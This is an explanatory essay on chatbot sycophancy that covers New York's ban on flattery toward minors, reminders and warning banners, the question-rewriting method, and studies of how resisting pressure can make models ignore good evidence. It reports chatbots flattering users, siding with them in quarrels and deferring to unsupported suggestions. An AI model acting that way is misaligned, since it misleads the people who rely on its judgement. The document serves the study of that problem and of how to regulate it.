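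Reminders might also increase how much people confide in a chatbot and depend on it, according to Michigan State University (2026). A teenager who fears gossip may confide in a chatbot because it isn't a classmate, so a reminder that it isn't human confirms that it is safe to tell. A widower who enjoys an evening chat already knows that nobody is there, and the reminder would make him think about it every three hours.

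The paper is an opinion piece that gives reasons to expect harm but cites no trial that found any. Those who favour reminders can reply that some users, particularly children, may forget what they are talking to during a long conversation. They can also cite the trial of Dana's banner, in which the AI-only notice did not make people feel less understood. But probably few of those participants were attached to a chatbot they had only just started using, and they saw the notice in a single conversation.

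A longer trial of reminders with lonely users could settle much of this. It would be feasible, since Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,026 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in a study of relationship-seeking AI. Until someone runs one, I think the objection is strong enough to argue against repeated notices for adults who already know they are using an AI. The benefit to them seems close to zero, so even a small harm would outweigh it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think some reminders could be useful if companies word and time them carefully.

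### New York's ban on flattery for minors

On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that goes beyond notices. Starting January 1, 2027, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits companies from giving minors chatbots with any of 12 "unsafe AI companion features". One is to "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others include suggesting that the chatbot is alive or "experiences human emotions", implying a personal relationship with the user, and presenting replies as its personal opinions. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

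The law covers more than products sold as companions. It applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", except tools restricted to purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general-purpose assistant that helps with homework and also discusses quarrels would not be exempt.

The law may also affect adults, because a company can provide the listed features only after using an approved method to determine that a user isn't a minor. It can't just take an adult's word. If Dana lived in New York, her chatbot's maker could either remove the flattery for everyone in the state or check her age. So the law designs the hazard out for minors, but it works more like a prescription for adults, since the chatbot could flatter Dana as much as before once she had proved her age.

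The statute doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said the omission raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). Jim Steyer, head of the campaign group Common Sense Media, called the statute the country's strongest law on children's AI safety. The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, opposed an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that it was too broad and would cover educational and research tools that help minors.

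Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about a quarrel like Dana's. No court has interpreted the law yet, but its text suggests the following.

| Possible reply | Likely position under the law |
|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting." | Probably allowed, as a direct response to what the user said |
| "I feel so sad for you." | Probably prohibited, because it suggests human emotion |
| "What a thoughtful question!" | Unclear; it is flattery, but so is much ordinary politeness |
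| "You were right to cancel." | Unclear; it depends on whether she was right, which the chatbot can't know |
| "You fell out with her last month too." | Probably prohibited, because it uses personal information from an earlier session |

The last reply might have been useful. A monthly note telling a user how often the chatbot had sided with them would need the same kind of memory, so this law could stop a company from sending one to a teenager.

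*New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an early draft of the law prohibited only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. That wording would have allowed a tutor to praise an essay, but it would probably also have allowed a chatbot to take a teenager's side in a family quarrel, since nobody's safety is obviously at stake. Legislators removed the safety condition, which extended the rule to the everyday flattery that most users receive but made it much vaguer.

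Vagueness matters more when penalties are high. Suppose 100,000 New York teenagers each receive 20 replies a day, and one reply in 1,000 crosses the line. If a court treated every such reply as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for one day would be:

$$100{,}000\times 20\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\$25{,}000=\$50\text{ million}$$

The statute doesn't specify whether to count replies, users or products, and a court could impose much less. But a cautious company might remove warmth along with flattery, because a cold reply carries no legal risk. The attorney general can write rules under the law and could use them to define sycophancy. The definition by Li and colleagues would be a reasonable start, though their annotators did not always agree on how to apply it.

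California had already taken a different route in September 2026, when its governor signed a law under which chatbot developers must work out what dangers their products pose to children, show what they have done to remove them, and let an independent auditor check. The law restores something like the outside audits that legislators had dropped from SB 243, and leaves more of the design to the companies.

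### Turning statements into questions

Companies can reduce sycophancy before anyone agrees on which replies count as flattery. One of the simplest methods comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that made or denied the same claim, varying the certainty and point of view. They gave the 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI models grade the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

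Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, or about 3.6 points on the scale. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the replies were, so "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than a plain statement.

The researchers then tested ways to apply this finding. In one version, the chatbot rewrote the user's statement as a question and then answered it. In another, one model rewrote the statement and passed only the question to a second model. The table shows how much each method reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score, calculated from the coefficients in their statistical model.

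| Method | Reduction in the odds |
|---|---|
| Telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| One model rewrites the statement and answers it | 62% |
| One model rewrites the statement, another answers it | 81% |

Explicitly telling a model to avoid sycophancy may be unreliable. In tests of six models, *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that this instruction could increase sycophancy.

A chatbot that automatically rewrote statements as questions would protect Dana without any effort on her part. The AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* also recommends that users do this themselves, but then Dana would have to remember to do it. Her message that evening said, roughly, that she was exhausted and had every right to cancel. She would have to ask whether she had the right instead.

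The grading somewhat favours this method. A reply can hardly agree with an opinion that the user hasn't given, so questions were bound to score low on some of the criteria. The method is meant to work this way, but the scores don't show that the advice was any better. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 graded their own replies as well as GPT-4o's. All the prompts were artificial, and each led to a single reply.

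In a real quarrel, changing "I was right to cancel" to "Was I right to cancel?" removes Dana's verdict but keeps her version of the facts. The rewritten question might also leave out that she feels terrible, and then nothing in it would prompt the second model to comfort her.

Dubois and colleagues also tested rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes", which reduced sycophancy only slightly, and less than the plain instruction did. Describing a quarrel between two sisters without saying which one is the user might still work, because "the user believes" still reveals which side the user is on.

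### When a chatbot stops listening

Training a chatbot to resist its users can also make it ignore good reasons. Suppose it tells Dana that she let her sister down, and Dana then adds that she had a high fever and had found a neighbour to mind the children. The chatbot should change its answer in that case, but not if Dana only repeats that she was right.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two reactions separately in four small open models. They asked each model a factual question. If the model answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer without evidence and recorded whether the model switched to it. If the model answered wrongly, they gave it a note with supporting evidence and recorded whether it corrected its answer. Then they trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. The table gives the results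 for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

| Type of question | Giving in to pressure | Accepting good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Mathematical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 |

The training reduced sycophancy on all four sets of questions, but on two of them it also made the model much worse at accepting corrections. Training for both goals together helped, but it still failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The conflict isn't inevitable, however, since Llama improved at both on obscure facts even with the simpler training.

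The larger models of 2026 show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four of them multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time, so Opus looks far less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted the reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. The ratios are almost identical:

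$$\frac{27}{21}\approx 1.29\qquad\frac{98}{78}\approx 1.26$$

Both models gave the better source only slightly more weight than they gave the user. On this test, Opus was less easily swayed than Sonnet but hardly better at telling good reasons from bad ones. A regulator who measured only how often a chatbot agrees with users would miss this weakness.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which suggests that this kind of deference isn't mainly an attempt to please. But both studies used questions with correct answers, and neither measured praise or taking sides in a quarrel. Stopping a chatbot from praising Dana may be easier than teaching it when to believe her.

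Another option is to adjust how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its users. Kirk and colleagues changed the internal activity of an open model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and social, without making it less coherent. A company could offer a similar setting, but Dana might well choose the warmest version, and warmth is not what misleads her.

### Who should do the work

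Warnings are cheaper than these alternatives, leave people freer to use the chatbot as they like, and are quicker to introduce, since companies can add one within days. A banner also doesn't require anyone to decide which replies are flattery, which is the hardest part of enforcing New York's law. Laughery and Wogalter caution that companies shouldn't use the unreliability of warnings as an excuse to leave them out.

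Critics object that warnings make users responsible for a fault in the product. That is fair to users when they can protect themselves, as they can by wearing gloves to handle bleach. But Dana can't tell which replies to doubt, while the company can measure how often its chatbot flatters people and fix the chatbot. In American product lawsuits, experts for the injured person often argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer product instead of relying on a warning (In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*). The same argument could apply to chatbots, and a warning banner might help the user's case by showing that the company knew about the problem.

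A second criticism is that warnings give false assurance. There is little sign of this among users, since the sycophancy banners slightly lowered their trust. The greater risk may be that companies and legislators feel they have dealt with sycophancy once a notice is on the screen.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejects both warning labels and bans. Writing for the foundation in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that policymakers should not rely on labels to teach users about harms, "scapegoat sycophancy" or regulate time limits. Ambrose would give parents better controls and let them mark a device as a child's, so that apps with age-restricted content can recognise it without checking everyone's age. Parents know their own children better than a legislature does, and this approach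 avoids the age checks that New York's law may impose on adults.

But parental controls suit visible problems, such as sexual content or hours of use. A parent who sets a two-hour limit still won't know if the chatbot has told their daughter she was right in every quarrel of the past month. To find out, they would have to read her conversations, and some of those quarrels may have been with them. Parental controls also don't help Dana, who is an adult.

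Guards and warnings can also supplement a better design, as when a power station has a fence with a sign on it. With a chatbot, however, a general warning becomes less useful as the design improves. If a company halved the flattery in the earlier example, 12 or 13 people in every 100 would still receive it. A banner that made one reader in ten discount the reply would then protect about one of those 12 or 13, and lead almost nine others to discount sound advice. To address the remaining flattery, the company would do better to mark the replies in which the chatbot sided with the user after hearing only one account.
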